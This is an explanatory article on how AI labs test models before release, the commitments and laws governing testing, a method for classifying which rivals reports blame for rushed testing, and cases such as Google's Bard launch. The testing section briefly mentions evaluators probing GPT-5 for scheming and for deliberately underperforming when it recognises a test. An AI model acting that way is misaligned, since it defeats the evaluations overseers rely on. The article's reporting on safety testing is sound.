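# Which competitors are blamed when AI labs cut safety testing before a release

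## How AI models are tested before release, and who competes with whom

Before releasing a new model to the public, AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test it for abilities that could cause serious harm and for ways around its safeguards. They also compete to release first. Since late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, reporters, employees and plaintiffs have repeatedly said that a lab shortened or skipped testing to get a product out sooner. They usually attribute the hurry to a rival in the same country, a Chinese model, "the race" in general, or something inside the company, such as a funding round or a fixed launch date.

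For example, in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's summary of the same article, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, gives the figures as six months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. It also reports that the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies like OpenAI itself. OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

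The testing window is the time between testers getting a model and its public release. Testing is compressed when that window is shorter than the lab's earlier practice, its own plan or its testers' request. By the reported figures, o3's window was much shorter than OpenAI's earlier practice. Those figures don't show whether the tests were any worse, or whether Meta, Google and xAI were the real reason OpenAI hurried.

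### From the end of training to launch

Testers first check whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or manipulate people on a large scale. Some tests are fixed sets of questions, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, an example in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Others need people to work with the model. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to work through biology scenarios they had devised, from start to finish. They used a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, because the ordinary version might have refused, leaving testers with little evidence of what it knew. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

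Fine-tuning takes more work because it requires custom datasets and outside experts. Testers train a copy of the model further on specialist data to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder. Outsource Accelerator quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the commitment and added that if OpenAI was not following through, "the public deserves to know".

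The lab decides which dangers belong on the list and can later change it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

In addition to capability tests, labs use red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards and try to make the model misbehave. Lab staff do much of this work, and outside evaluators do some of it. Outside groups tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, offensive hacking, and planning laboratory work, and for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its overseers. Several could read the model's written reasoning, which might show that it was deliberately underperforming because it had recognized that it was being tested.

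OpenAI says these evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay them regardless of the result. The contract excerpts OpenAI released treat both the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator who thought the testing period was too short would have trouble saying so openly, which is one reason to expect such complaints to reach the public through unnamed sources.

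The lab's leaders then review the results internally and decide whether to launch the model, add safeguards or wait. At launch, the lab publishes a system card (some labs call it a model card), which reports its safety tests. Outsiders rely heavily on this document because it is often the only detailed account of what the lab tested and found.

### What a short window can miss

Testers found certain dangers in GPT-4 only after two months, according to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, which briefly retells the Financial Times article and is weak evidence for the claim. If the claim is right, a few days of testing would have missed those dangers.

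Outside review is also slow. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), it asked outside assessors to check its fine-tuning tests rather than repeat them. OpenAI says the exchange lasted several weeks and that the assessors' comments changed the final procedure. This probably could not have been done in days.

A lab can gain time by giving testers a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in development, as OpenAI has done since GPT-4. But the public may then get a model that differs from the one tested. Outsource Accelerator reports that a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to evaluate one version and release another. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The length of a testing period is still an imperfect measure of how much testing the released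 model received, because a lab could hand over an early checkpoint, count a long testing period from that day, and leave the finished model almost untested.

A shorter testing window can also make testing look weaker than it is. Software now runs tests that took people weeks in 2023, and a lab can save time by reusing last year's test suite. A shorter window is still some evidence of weaker testing, especially when the testers themselves complain.

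### The promises that labs made

Until 2026, a lab that rushed its safety testing broke, at most, a voluntary promise. In July 2023, several companies, including OpenAI and Google, accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases, focusing particularly on biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. They also promised to publish a report with each significant release that covered the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

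The text has gaps that make it hard to judge whether a lab rushed its testing. It sets no minimum testing time. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that it also did not settle whether outside experts would get the release version or an earlier one, or whether senior managers had to hear the red team's results before deciding whether to launch. A lab could therefore give outsiders three days with an early checkpoint and still claim to have kept its promise. The text also covers only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a lab could argue that a cheaper or smaller model fell outside it.

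The second set of promises came out of a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including xAI and a Chinese lab, Zhipu, according to the list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More organizations had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That promise was at issue when Google and xAI later released models with late or missing system cards. The Seoul text has no minimum testing time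 either, and it does not cover GPT-4o, which OpenAI released eight days before the signing after testing that employees later described as rushed.

Each signatory also had to publish its own safety framework. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks are more specific than the joint promises because they tie particular tests and safeguards to particular levels of capability. They are also easier to change, since the Seoul commitments let a company revise its approach as the science develops, as long as it explains the revision publicly.

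### What the law now requires

California was the first American state to turn part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do so in a system card. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

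SB 53 also leaves the length of testing to the developer. Current law does not set "a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release" (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). But a lab that wrote a minimum testing period into its framework and then ignored it would be breaking the law. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing safety risks when they report to an authority. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, which would go considerably further than current law.

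New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, which closely tracks the California law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois law also requires annual audits by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to KPMG, which warns that the federal government may challenge state rules of this kind. The federal government has actively opposed state efforts to regulate frontier models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

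The European Union's formal rules go further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks including cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Most providers were expected to show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though they may comply another way. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Its parent body, the AI Office, sent providers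 its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

All of this came too late to apply to most of the well-known cases of compressed testing, which date from 2022 to 2025. They have to be judged against voluntary promises, and the earliest cases came before even the White House commitments.

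### The labs and their home countries

A named competitor is a domestic rival if its headquarters are in the same country as the lab that hurried, and a foreign rival if they are elsewhere. The table lists the main labs as of late 2026. Its last column refers to the original sixteen companies on the UK government's list.

| Lab | Home country | Main models | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
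| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Yes |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Yes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | United States | Grok | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | No |
| Zhipu | China | GLM | Yes |

Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, but the company that owns it and releases its models is American. xAI was a separate company until February 2026, when it became part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Both are American, so older reports that name xAI as a rival still count as naming an American company. Microsoft, also American, matters mainly as OpenAI's largest early backer and as the owner of the search engine Bing.

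Which rival gets the blame matters because each explanation points to a different remedy. If labs hurry to launch before Google, a minimum testing window binding on OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI could remove much of the reason, since it would delay them all without changing their order. A single American legislature could pass such a rule. If labs hurry to avoid losing to China, the same rule looks like a handicap, because it would slow the American labs while DeepSeek and Alibaba carried on. People who believe this explanation will look to an agreement between governments or limits on China's access to advanced chips, or will conclude that the risk of testing less is worth taking. If the hurry comes from a funding round or a launch party already on the calendar, neither a treaty nor export controls would do much, and changing who in the company has the authority to delay a release would probably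 help more.

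## How to classify the cause that a report gives

A reader can classify any report in four steps: decide what kind of event it describes, trace the account to its original report, sort the reasons into five classes, and record who gave each reason and how firmly. The result is an attributed cause, meaning what a source says made the lab hurry, whether or not the source is right. Without rules written in advance, people who want a minimum testing window and people who want tighter limits on chip exports to China can more easily read the same vague article and each find the cause they expected.

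### Why the rules come before the reading

Classifying the cause that a report gives is a simple form of content analysis. Klaus Krippendorff, one of the method's main theorists, defined it as "a research technique for making replicable and valid inferences from texts" (quoted in Gheyle and Jacobs, *Content Analysis*). "Replicable" means that another person, working alone from the same instructions, would get the same result. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff therefore tells researchers to write the instructions without reference to the texts they will classify.

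Readers who make up rules as they go tend to bend them toward what they expect. Suppose a reader who suspects China finds the phrase "the global AI race" in the tenth report and decides that it means China. The count now includes a Chinese rival that no source named, and the reader classified the first nine reports under a different rule.

Krippendorff's standard can't be met here, because anyone who has followed AI news since 2022 already knows some of the reports. Ahmed (2026) used a workable compromise in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, a study of Bangladeshi headlines about a measles outbreak. Ahmed tried the rules on 20 headlines, then locked them before labelling the rest. The rules were strict, so a headline that mentioned a shortage without asserting fault did not count as blame. Only 37 of the 403 headlines blamed anyone or anything, and 32 of those blamed failures of policy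 or health programs rather than named politicians. A looser rule could easily have found the political blame that seemed likely, since the outbreak followed a change of government and a vaccine shortage.

The rules also have to separate causes from remedies. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that a news frame, a way of selecting and stressing parts of a story, can define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment and suggest remedies. Only the diagnosis matters here. In *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, Shanto Iyengar similarly separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for fixing it. A senator who calls for export controls on chips has proposed a remedy without saying that a Chinese model made any lab hurry.

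The rules have to forbid inferring a cause from the remedy that a source favors. Readers will be tempted to do this because the remedy people favor often matches the cause they blame. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) examined comments on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, about an apparent influx of male users during the World Cup. In the 70 comments that gave both a cause and a response, the two were strongly associated. Commenters who blamed the recommendation algorithm mostly turned to technical fixes such as filtering their feeds, while those who blamed other users more often favored confronting, blocking or educating them.

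Overall impressions are unreliable too. In Iyengar's experiments, as Springer and Harwood (2023) summarize them, viewers tended to blame government programs or the economy when coverage treated poverty as a broad social problem, and more often blamed the poor when it showed particular poor people. Similarly, a long article about one launch may leave readers blaming the chief executive, and a survey of the industry may leave them blaming "the race", even if both contain the same explanation. This is only an analogy, because Iyengar studied television audiences and social issues. But people who classify reports are readers too, so it is safer for them to classify particular words than their impression of the whole piece.

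### Decide what kind of event it was

A report of a "rushed" release may describe compressed testing, a late or missing system card, or only a fast launch, where the model came out early or soon after the previous one. Reports of the third kind contain nothing about testing.

The word "rushed" is not enough to show that testing was compressed. The report also needs some comparison, though not necessarily in numbers. For example, it counts as a comparison if a tester asked for more time and didn't get it.

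A missing system card does not prove that a lab skipped testing. A lab can test a model for two months and publish nothing, or publish a long system card after a week of testing. Failing to publish one is a failure of disclosure, and it leaves outsiders unable to tell how much testing the lab did. For both the testing window and the system card, the release date should be the first day the public could use the model, even if the lab called it a "preview" or an "experiment", so that a lab can't change the classification by changing the label.

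One release can involve more than one kind of event, and a cause given for one doesn't count as the cause of another. For example, if a tester says that a lab cut its tests short to beat Google, and the lab then publishes the system card a month late, the delay still has no stated cause.

### Trace the account to its original report

An original report is the first publication to use its own sources for an event. A retelling relies on an original report and adds no sources. If forty websites repeat one article that blames Google, the article and its retellings count as one report.

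Medical reviewers have the same problem when several articles describe one clinical trial. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, says it is wrong to treat several reports of one study as several studies, but it also tells reviewers to keep the extra reports because they may contain useful details. Retellings likewise get their own classification, in a separate list, and never add to the count of original reports. When the original is behind a paywall, the fullest retelling can stand in for it, as long as the reader marks it as a substitute. Semafor's and The Decoder's summaries of the Financial Times article on o3 are retellings of this kind.

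Retellings don't always credit the original. Li and colleagues suggest matching medical reports by details such as authors, locations and numbers of participants. Reports on AI releases can be matched by the model, the number of days and the wording of quotations. If a reporter repeats another newspaper's story and adds an interview with a tester, only the interview counts as new evidence.

Without this rule, a claim looks confirmed when it has only been repeated. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced two figures through almost 3,700 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5% of the documents that others cited for these figures contained original data. In 9% of the citation paths, an approximate or hedged claim became a definite one,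 as when "40–45%" turned into "40%", and in about 8% a definite claim became hedged. A retelling could likewise turn "partly to keep up with Google" into "because of Google", or the other way round.

It is also worth tracing a claim all the way back to the original, because an intermediate retelling may already have strengthened it. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) compared journal articles with the press releases and news stories about them. For studies that had found only a correlation, 49% of the news stories used stronger causal language than the journal article. The figure was 82% when the press release had already exaggerated and 16% when it hadn't. This doesn't prove that the press releases misled the journalists, and company news may work differently from health news.

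Two original reports of the same release stay separate even if they disagree, because merging them would hide the disagreement. For example, *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets put more of the responsibility for a mass shooting on the gunman, while right-leaning outlets also pointed to his broken family.

### Sort the reasons into five classes

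Next, the reader marks every passage in which someone gives a reason for the hurry, and asks of each one, "What actors or forces does this frame attribute the cause of the problem to?" The question comes from *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news about mpox, which put it to a language model. The reader then assigns each answer to one class.

| Class | What the source blames |
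|---|---|
| Domestic rival | A named competitor with headquarters in the same country as the lab that hurried |
| Foreign rival | A named competitor with headquarters in another country |
| Unnamed competition | "The race" or "competitors", with no company or country named |
| Internal cause | A reason inside the lab, such as a funding round, a revenue target or a fixed launch date |
| No cause given | Nothing |

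The same company can therefore fall into different classes, because Google is a domestic rival to OpenAI but a foreign rival to the French company Mistral. Phrases that name a country but no company, such as "Chinese labs" or "the race with China", count as naming a rival from that country, so for an American lab they go under foreign rival. Putting them under unnamed competition would hide whether the rival is domestic or foreign, which the classes are meant to show.

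Krippendorff wants each marked passage to have only one class per question. A report can still fall into several classes because it can contain several passages. A passage can be as short as a name, so a sentence that blames Google and DeepSeek contains two passages.

A spokesperson may explain a shorter testing window by saying that automation has made testing faster. This amounts to denying that anyone hurried, so it belongs under "no cause given", with a note of the denial. There may still have been a cause, and the source may have had an opinion about it. Zhou and Zhou make the same point about their "none" category, which included about a third of their 262 comments.

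When a report gives several causes, the reader records the one that it marks as decisive with words such as "mainly", "above all" or "the real reason". If there are no such words, the reader leaves the entry blank and doesn't treat the order of a list as a ranking. If a tester blames Google and the lab's spokesperson blames a fixed launch date, the reader classifies each passage separately and records no decisive cause for the report.

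Zhou and Zhou gave each comment a single cause, the one it put in the foreground. That suits a two-line comment but would leave out much of a long news story. Entman criticized researchers who count all mentions as if they were equally prominent. A cause in the headline reaches more people than one in the twentieth paragraph, but editors often decide what is prominent, so prominence is weak evidence of what the source believes. It is therefore reasonable to classify the headline separately. *Claims of causality in health news* did this because sub-editors normally write the headlines and journalists write the stories. Semafor's headline on o3, for instance, describes OpenAI as racing "to innovate" and mentions no rival, while the newspaper's sources named three.

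### Record who speaks and how strong the link is

Each passage also gets a speaker. There are five kinds:

- An insider is a current or former employee, or an outside tester hired by the lab, who had direct knowledge of the release.
- A company spokesperson is anyone who gives the lab's official account, including its chief executive.
- A reporter speaks in their own voice when they give a reason without attributing it to anyone.
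- A plaintiff is someone suing the lab, speaking through a court filing.
- An outside critic is anyone else, including a former employee who left before the release and knows about it only from the news.

The people who give a cause differ in what they know and want. A tester knows how many days the test took but may be guessing why the executives set the deadline. A spokesperson probably knows the reason but has an interest in how it sounds, and a plaintiff wants to win the case. When a reporter cites "people familiar with the matter" and doesn't say whether they worked on the release, the passage is classified under the reporter, because readers have only the reporter's word that these people were in a position to know.

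The link between a competitor and a cut in testing has three levels of strength. A stated cause uses words such as "because", "in order to" or "under pressure from". Two facts placed side by side are joined only by "after", "as" or "amid", or by nothing at all. In a reader's inference, the report gives only one of the facts and the reader supplies the other. Entman notes that people can "forge linkages not made explicitly in the text". Such a link may be correct, but it comes from the reader rather than the source.

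*The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, an earlier study by the group behind the press-release research, used a finer scale of seven levels, running from no statement through "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". But *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that readers did not consistently rank phrases such as "might", "linked to" and "associated with" against one another, though they did consistently rank "can cause" and plain causal statements higher. A seven-level scale would therefore draw distinctions that readers don't make consistently. The same finding suggests classifying hedged claims, such as "The lab may have hurried because of Google", with facts placed side by side, one level below a stated cause.

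Neither Ahmed nor Zhou and Zhou treats a mere mention as an attribution, so both would leave out the middle level. That is reasonable, because reporters often mention a rival's launch only as background. But a reporter who puts two launches in one sentence may be hinting at a connection they cannot prove. Recording these cases at their own level makes it possible to include or exclude them in a later count. To keep out ordinary background, the two facts must appear in the same sentence or in neighboring ones.

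### Six invented examples

All six sentences in this table are invented. The lab in them is an imaginary American company, although the rivals are real.

| Invented sentence | Event | Class and strength | Decisive cause | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A tester said the lab allowed five days instead of the usual three weeks because it wanted to beat Google, Meta and DeepSeek." | Compressed testing | Domestic rival (stated); foreign rival (stated) | Blank | Insider |
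| "A professor said the lab had halved its usual testing time to get ahead of London-based Google DeepMind." | Compressed testing | Domestic rival (stated) | Only one given | Outside critic |
| "The lab launched a month early because of the global AI race, its spokesperson said." | Fast launch | Unnamed competition (stated) | Only one given | Company spokesperson |
| "Testing ended a week ahead of plan because the launch was fixed for Monday, the day before Meta's conference." | Compressed testing | Internal cause (stated); domestic rival (side by side) | Blank | Reporter |
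| "The lab released its model without a system card, eight days after DeepSeek released a new one." | Missing system card | Foreign rival (side by side) | Blank | Reporter |
| "The complaint alleges that executives cut the planned tests short partly to keep up with xAI but mainly to close a funding round." | Compressed testing | Domestic rival (stated); internal cause (stated) | Internal cause | Plaintiff |

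The tester lists two American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, but the report counts once as domestic and once as foreign. Counting each name would make a report look more domestic just because the reporter had room for a longer list. It would also be wrong to leave out DeepSeek because it comes last, or to class the report as only foreign because the Chinese name stands out.

Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it is based in London. The class depends on where the parent company is headquartered, so Google DeepMind counts as American, even though the professor calls it "London-based." This choice is debatable, and someone who cares about where researchers work might choose differently. It makes sense for the question of remedies, since an American rule on testing would bind the company that releases the models. Google DeepMind also counts as American when it is the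 lab that hurried.

"The global AI race" includes the lab's American competitors, so the phrase doesn't refer specifically to China. If the spokesperson had said "the race with China", the class would be foreign rival. The spokesperson's sentence also doesn't mention testing, so it isn't evidence that competition shortened the tests.

The rule is to follow the explanation back as far as the source takes it and no further. A launch date is an internal cause only when the source doesn't trace it to something outside the lab. For the launch before Meta's conference, the reporter says that the fixed date cut the tests short and mentions the conference, but doesn't say that anyone chose the date because of it. The date is therefore an internal cause. If the reporter had written that the launch was "fixed for Monday to upstage Meta's conference", the only class would be domestic rival, as a stated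 cause.

In the DeepSeek sentence, "after" gives only the order of events. The lab might have planned its release for months, and even if it hurried because of DeepSeek, that wouldn't show that it skipped any tests. If the reporter had left DeepSeek out, a reader who remembered its launch could still connect it to the release. The class would then be "no cause given", and a separate note would list DeepSeek as the reader's inference.

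## Google's "code red" and the release of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within four months Microsoft and Google had both launched chatbots despite warnings from their own staff. Most reports on this period blame competition for the rush. When they name a competitor, they name an American one, usually OpenAI or, for ChatGPT's own release, Anthropic.

### From ChatGPT to Bard

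In December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that ChatGPT's release had led Google's management to declare a "code red". A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on search ads, and digital ads had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before. Citing a memo and an audio recording, the reporters wrote that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of many groups to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Google had also reassigned teams, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to help develop and release new AI products.

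In January, The New York Times (2023) reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the Times also described a "green lane" that would shorten Google's process for assessing and reducing potential harms. The Inquirer's article, which included interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, concluded that the attention around ChatGPT was pressuring both companies to move faster, "potentially sweeping safety concerns aside". Around the end of the month, according to Fortune (2023), CNBC reported on an internal memo that asked one Google team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT".

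Fortune (2023) reported that Google announced Bard on February 6 as an "experimental" service. The next day, Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, at a speed that surprised Google, according to Mollman (2023). Astronomers then noticed that an advertisement for Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken it in 2004. The error surfaced on February 8, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed nearly 8% lower that day, according to the online book *Neuron Makers*.

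Google opened Bard to some users on March 21, six weeks after announcing it. In a memo that day, Pichai told staff that 80,000 employees had helped test it and warned that "things will go wrong", according to *Google CEO tells employees that 80,000 of them helped test Bard AI* (2023). The complaints that followed were mostly about what Google did with the test results.

### The warnings about Bard

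Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (April 2023) gives the fullest account, citing internal documents and 18 current and former Google workers. One employee who tried Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

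Bloomberg also reported that Google lowered its standards. The company scored products on their readiness in several categories and still required 100% in some, such as child safety. But in December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group charged with upholding Google's AI principles that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a newspaper article that drew on interviews with 11 current and former employees, reported that Google had lowered the bar for launching experimental AI tools to smaller groups.

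People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who judged that a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers was appropriate. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its principles.

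The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, also from April, cites 15 current and former employees of the two companies and internal documents. Two people familiar with the process said that two reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had in fact added more risks.

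The two newspapers may have talked to some of the same people, so their accounts may not be independent. But Gennai's replies largely confirm the main events: her team raised risks, she changed their document, and Google launched Bard. She disputes that she softened the document and that the decision was hers alone.

Neither article gives the number of days the reviewers had. Bard still counts as compressed testing, but only narrowly, because recommending against an imminent launch because the product isn't ready amounts to asking for more time. Employees also told Bloomberg that rapid development left too little time to study potential harms, but they were describing Google's AI products in general. Neither article includes a complaint about a missing system card, which became an issue for Google only with its later Gemini models.

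Both articles blame OpenAI for the hurry. Bloomberg wrote that ChatGPT's debut "sent Google scrambling" to put generative AI into its most important products, and that Google wanted to revitalize its maturing search business, ideally before Microsoft-backed OpenAI beat it to the technology. The Times wrote that ChatGPT's "surprising success" had made Google and Microsoft more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines.

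The Times also reviewed a recording in which Gennai described a meeting held after ChatGPT's release. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told executives there that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In Gennai's retelling, Walker called this "the company priority", asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." This is good evidence that the order to hurry came from the top, but it doesn't explain why Google was hurrying.

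ChatGPT probably sped Google up. Three people told the Times that Google had held back a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 because it seemed too risky, and the January memo included a request for a response to ChatGPT by name. But ChatGPT doesn't explain why Google's reviewers had so little power. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. More than a dozen employees said a turning point came in 2020 and 2021, when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team.

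### Who declared the "code red"

The two early New York Times reports differ on who declared the "code red". In December it was "Google's management", and in January it was Pichai. Pichai denied the January version on March 31, in an interview with the newspaper's podcast Hard Fork, which Newton and Roose (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, conducted. "I did not issue a code red," Pichai said, while allowing that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. Pichai also confirmed telling teams to move with urgency. The denial is therefore narrow, and it is compatible with the December report. (OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own in December 2025, as Google caught up.)

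Pichai attributed the urgency to an exciting moment and to an internal cause, the responsibility to deliver "given all the investment we have put into it", rather than to OpenAI. He presented the green lane as a way for a large company to avoid bottlenecks, and said Google's commitment to safety was unwavering. He also said Google had deliberately launched Bard with one of its smaller models because it wanted to be sure it could handle a more capable one.

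The choice of a smaller model counts in Google's favor. But Google's chief executive has an obvious reason not to admit that a much smaller company forced Google to hurry. The internal memo about ChatGPT is better evidence of why Google did the work than a podcast interview.

### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

About ten months before Bard's launch, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft also wrote warnings that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking, according to The New York Times. Five current and former employees said that Microsoft didn't consistently enforce or follow its responsible AI guidelines. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that six years of work on AI and ethics had allowed the company to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Nobody in the article said that Microsoft had shortened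 its tests or refused testers more time, so Bing counts here only as a fast launch.

The Times attributed both companies' behavior to a race for generative AI that became frantic after ChatGPT. That explanation fits Google better than Microsoft, because OpenAI was Microsoft's partner and some of Microsoft's hurry began before ChatGPT came out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, and it laid off the remaining few the following March. The Times described Microsoft's weekly product releases as an effort to fulfill the plans Nadella had set in motion in the summer of 2022, which is an internal cause.

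Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, gave a more general reason for speed in an email that the Times saw. Schillace wrote that the first company to introduce a product "is the long-term winner just because they ...". Schillace named no competitor in the quoted words and wrote them in March, a month after the Bing launch, so they are weak evidence of why Microsoft launched when it did.

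Google was Microsoft's obvious rival in search. In the Hard Fork interview, Roose recalled Nadella saying that the new Bing would make Google want to "come out and dance". The remark shows that Nadella wanted to challenge Google, but he did not offer it as a reason for cutting corners on safety.

### ChatGPT's own hurried release

OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT out too. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints in full a February 2023 New York Times column by Kevin Roose about the release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, an executive told employees to release a chatbot based on an older model in two weeks, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. Some executives worried that "rival companies might upstage them", according to three people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings. They also thought an early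 release could help them collect feedback to improve GPT-4. Roose didn't name the rivals, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) names one rival, Anthropic. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ordered staff to fast-track a chatbot after hearing that Anthropic was working on one. OpenAI officials had at one point considered a launch in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. One of the four recalled the sudden change of plan as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Reuters and Roose agree on the timing and the earlier plan, so Anthropic was probably among Roose's unnamed "rival companies". Unnamed competitors in other reports are not necessarily American.

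Neither account mentions safety tests that OpenAI cut short, so ChatGPT counts only as another fast launch. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former board member Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness. Her complaint was about the lack of consultation and doesn't explain why OpenAI hurried.

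### Anthropic's delay and "Decoding Intentions"

Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race", and called the delay "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

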